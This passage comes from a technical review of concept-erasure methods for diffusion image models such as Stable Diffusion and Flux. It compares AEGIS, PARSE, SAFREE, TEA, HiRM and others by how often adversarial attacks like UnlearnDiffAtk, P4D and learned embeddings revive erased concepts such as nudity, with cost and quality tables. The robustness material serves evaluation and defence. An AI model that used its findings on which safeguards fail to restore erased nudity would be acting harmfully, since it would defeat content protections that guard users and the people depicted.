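If two weights have moved by (1, 0) from their starting values and the erasure gradient is (−2, 1), the plain training step goes against the gradient, in the direction (2, −1), and takes the first weight further from its start. With ω = 1, the corrected gradient is (0, 1) and the step is (0, −1), which still helps the erasure but leaves the first weight where it is. With ω = 0.5, the step is (1, −1), which moves the first weight half as far as the plain step would. Starting with a small ω lets the erasure take effect before the limit on movement becomes strong.

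This improved both sides of the usual trade-off. Without the projection, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 26 percent of the time and FID was 19.84. With it, the figures were 8 percent and 17.43. These are the results for four concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose own FID was 16.70:

| Erased concept | P4D succeeds | UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity | 12% | 8% | 17.43 |
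| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 12% | 17.25 |
| Church | 28% | 6% | 19.06 |
| Parachute | 34% | 16% | 17.78 |

For nudity, P4D succeeded against STEREO 46 percent of the time in the same tests, and STEREO had a worse FID, 18.27. AEGIS also looks far better than AdvUnlearn, against which UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 65 percent of the time, but the comparison uses AdvUnlearn's weaker version, which trains the denoiser instead of the text encoder.

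A third of P4D attacks on AEGIS still produce the erased parachute or Van Gogh style, so it is robust mainly in comparison with other methods. Its protection of other concepts applies to the weights rather than the generated images, and a small change to the weights can still badly damage a nearby concept.

AEGIS takes 2.0 hours to erase a concept on an A6000 GPU, twice as long as ESD, while AdvUnlearn took 31 hours on the same machine. Two hours is reasonable for one concept in a model about to be released, but at that rate, erasing several hundred artists would take weeks.

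### PARSE: a search through the model's own vocabulary

PARSE, the method of *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, is the only one of these four whose published main comparison includes results against learned embeddings. It applies a formula to the values in cross-attention, and most of the method consists of choosing what the formula should remove and protect.

For every token in the text encoder's vocabulary, PARSE runs the denoiser on a prompt such as "a photo of [token]" and stores a condensed form of the prompt's contribution, ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅), as a fingerprint of how the token steers a picture. To erase a concept, it finds the tokens with fingerprints most similar to the concept's, then checks whether the concept appears in stored pictures of each token. For "apple", it would drop "fruit", because many pictures of fruit contain no apples. The remaining tokens form the erase set, and the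 rest of the vocabulary forms the retain set.

Let the columns of R be perpendicular unit vectors that span the retained values. PARSE removes from the erase directions everything they share with R, turns the remainder into perpendicular unit vectors E, and multiplies all values by

P = I − EEᵀ.

With the target (1, 0) and the retained vector (0.6, 0.8), the remainder is (0.64, −0.48), or (0.8, −0.6) at unit length. The edit leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged and shortens (1, 0) to (0.36, 0.48), which points in the retained direction, so the part of the target shared with the protected concept remains.

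The retain sets contain about 40,000 tokens on average, but an embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only 768 dimensions. That many vectors would normally span the whole space and leave no direction to erase. In practice, PARSE must treat some directions as free, as SPEED does, so its protection is approximate.

Finally, PARSE attacks its own result. It uses textual inversion to look for an embedding that revives the concept, and adds that embedding's value to the erase directions if enough of it lies outside both sets. It repeats this up to five times. The results, with Stable Diffusion's own FID at 14.23, include a striking failure by AdvUnlearn:

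| Method | Nudity: learned embedding | Van Gogh: learned embedding | Garbage truck: learned embedding | Nudity: UnlearnDiffAtk | FID after erasing nudity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 71.2% | 76.6% | 92.1% | 70.9% | 14.55 |
| AdvUnlearn | 67.7% | 54.9% | 91.3% | 5.4% | 15.82 |
| STEREO | 5.4% | 16.9% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 16.71 |
| PARSE | 3.4% | 6.0% | 8.6% | 5.4% | 14.24 |

AdvUnlearn stopped 95 percent of text attacks meant to produce nudity, but only a third of embedding attacks. TEA and HiRM edit the same component as AdvUnlearn, so they could have the same weakness.

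PARSE matches STEREO's resistance to the embedding attack with almost no change in FID. But that attack is a form of textual inversion, the same kind of search that both methods train against. Their low attack success rates therefore predict less about how well they would resist other kinds of attack.

The paper calls PARSE training-free because the method computes its final edit from a formula. But each of its searches takes up to 1,000 optimisation steps, and a complete erasure takes 10.7 minutes on one H100. Building the index of fingerprints and pictures, which is done once per base model, takes another 4.9 hours on several H100s.

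*To Erase, or Not to Erase* also proposes a single number for comparing methods, the Balanced Erasure Utility Score. It converts the attack success rate (ASR, in percent) and FID into scores between 0 and 1 and takes their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

score = 2rq / (r + q), where r = 1 − ASR/100 and q = 1 / (1 + ln(1 + FID)).

For learned embeddings and nudity, this gives 0.42 for PARSE, 0.41 for STEREO, 0.29 for AdvUnlearn and 0.28 for UCE. The order is sensible, but because of the logarithm, even heavy damage to a model lowers its score only a little. After 500 artist erasures, UCE's model had an FID of 72.4 and had stopped following its prompts. If no attack succeeded against such a model, it would score 0.32, higher than AdvUnlearn. The score also relies on FID, which does not detect harm to a few concepts, and it leaves out time.

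### Paying for each picture instead

Inference-time methods leave the model unedited. SAFREE, from 2025, finds words in the prompt whose embeddings lie close to an unsafe region and removes the part of those embeddings that points into it. Farashah and colleagues report that generating a picture with SAFREE takes about 1.5 times as long as normal, the same as with Safe Latent Diffusion. If a picture normally takes two seconds, SAFREE adds one second per picture, so the added time matches AdvUnlearn's 15 hours of training after 54,000 pictures and TEA's five seconds after five.

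SAFREE changes ordinary pictures only slightly, but the ready-made attacks succeeded against it more than half the time. TraSCE refines the negative prompt and corrects the latent at each step. In tests by Lee and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against TraSCE 17 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for SAFREE. GLoCE adds small gated modules to the denoiser, one per concept, and takes 20 percent more time per picture. It preserved other celebrities better than TEA did, but UnlearnDiffAtk brought back the erased ones in 38 percent of attempts, compared with 4 percent for TEA.

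VisualErase, from October 2026, acts on the image's denoising trajectory instead of on the prompt. This is sensible because an attack using a learned embedding or a prepared latent can avoid every suspicious word but must still produce an image of the concept.

For a hosted service, the choice between these methods and an edit is mostly a matter of cost.

### Do the methods carry over to newer models?

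Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux differ from it in ways that matter for erasure. They have no separate cross-attention layers, they use a large text encoder called T5 alongside CLIP, and they are rectified-flow models, which predict a direction from picture to noise instead of the noise itself.

The last difference is the easiest to handle. If a noisy latent is z_t = (1 − t)x + tn, a mixture of picture x and noise n, the model predicts v = n − x. The noise is then z_t + (1 − t)v, so ESD's target can be rewritten directly in terms of v. It is harder to decide which layers to train in place of cross-attention.

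Lee and colleagues compared several methods on Flux. For ESD and Concept Ablation, they trained the layers chosen by EraseAnything, a 2025 method designed for this model:

| Method on Flux | Ring-A-Bell succeeds | MMA-Diffusion succeeds | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 88.4% | 25.4% | 0.308 |
| UCE | 65.3% | 9.3% | 0.309 |
| ESD | 41.1% | 7.1% | 0.307 |
| HiRM, random vectors | 37.9% | 9.7% | 0.308 |
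| EraseAnything | 29.5% | 6.6% | 0.305 |
| Concept Ablation | 11.6% | 3.2% | 0.302 |
| ESD with HiRM | 12.6% | 3.3% | 0.306 |
| EraseAnything with HiRM | 3.2% | 2.5% | 0.305 |

ESD's method partly works on Flux. HiRM needed no training on Flux, because Flux uses the same CLIP encoder as older models and can use the edited version directly. The effect is surprisingly large, given that Flux takes only a summary of the prompt from CLIP and gets the individual words from T5, which HiRM doesn't change.

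HiRM combined with a method that edits the denoiser was far more robust than either alone, and the CLIP score barely changed. The combination is also harder to reverse, since replacing the encoder removes only half of it. But side effects can add up. When Lee and colleagues used HiRM to erase nudity and SPEED to erase 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, recognition of other celebrities fell from 88 to 79 percent.

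TEA also covers T5. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, using a separate discriminator for each of the model's three encoders, it reduced average attack success from 42.8 to 7.5 percent, while SAFREE and DES both left about 25 percent. It also lowered the CLIP score by 1.1 points, a larger drop than on the older model. Farashah and colleagues then moved the trained encoders to Flux, where attack success fell from 66 to 25 percent.

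Some of the remaining 25 percent are false alarms. NudeNet, the detector, flagged shoulders and midriffs on clothed people, perhaps because Flux draws skin more realistically. A vision-language model judged the same pictures and found far fewer unsafe ones. With Ring-A-Bell's prompts, it flagged 16 percent of pictures as unsafe after TEA, compared with NudeNet's 48 percent.

Newer training data and encoders can make erasure harder even when the architecture stays the same. UnlearnDiffAtk defeated AEGIS's nudity erasure 27 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, three times as often as on version 1.4. Fengpeng Li and colleagues suggest the newer encoder entangles concepts more.

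### The methods compared

Results from different papers can't be ranked against each other. For example, Farashah and colleagues found nudity in 68 percent of the images that unedited Flux generated from the MMA-Diffusion prompts, while Lee and colleagues found it in 25 percent. In the table, only rows with the same letter come from the same tests, and times for different letters were measured on different processors. All attack rates are for nudity. The fall in CLIP score is measured from each paper's own score for the original model, which is about 31. None of the tests includes further training of the edited model.

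| Test | Method | Time per concept | Attack success | Side effects | Kinds of attack tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | UCE | 2 s | 43% (ready-made prompts) | CLIP score −0.2 | Text |
| A | SAFREE | None, but 50% more time per picture | 56% (ready-made prompts) | CLIP score −0.3 | Text |
| A | AdvUnlearn | 15 h | 1.4% (ready-made prompts) | CLIP score −2.3 | Text |
| A | TEA | 5 s | 1.1% (ready-made prompts) | CLIP score −0.7; other celebrities 90% → 83% after ten erasures | Text |
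| B | ESD | 1.0 h | 73% (UnlearnDiffAtk) | CLIP score −0.9 | Text |
| B | AEGIS | 2.0 h | 8% (UnlearnDiffAtk) | CLIP score −0.8 | Text |
| C | UCE | Not compared | 35% (UnlearnDiffAtk) | CLIP score −0.9 | Text, completion, added noise |
| C | HiRM-S | 25 passes over one prompt | 19% (UnlearnDiffAtk) | CLIP score −0.9; unrelated concepts recognised in 81% | Text, completion, added noise |
| D | AdvUnlearn | Not compared | 5% (UnlearnDiffAtk), 68% (learned embedding) | CLIP score −3.1 | Text, learned embeddings |
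| D | STEREO | Not compared | 5% (UnlearnDiffAtk), 5% (learned embedding) | CLIP score −1.5 | Text, learned embeddings |
| D | PARSE | 10.7 min, plus 4.9 h once per base model | 5% (UnlearnDiffAtk), 3% (learned embedding) | CLIP score −0.1 | Text, learned embeddings |
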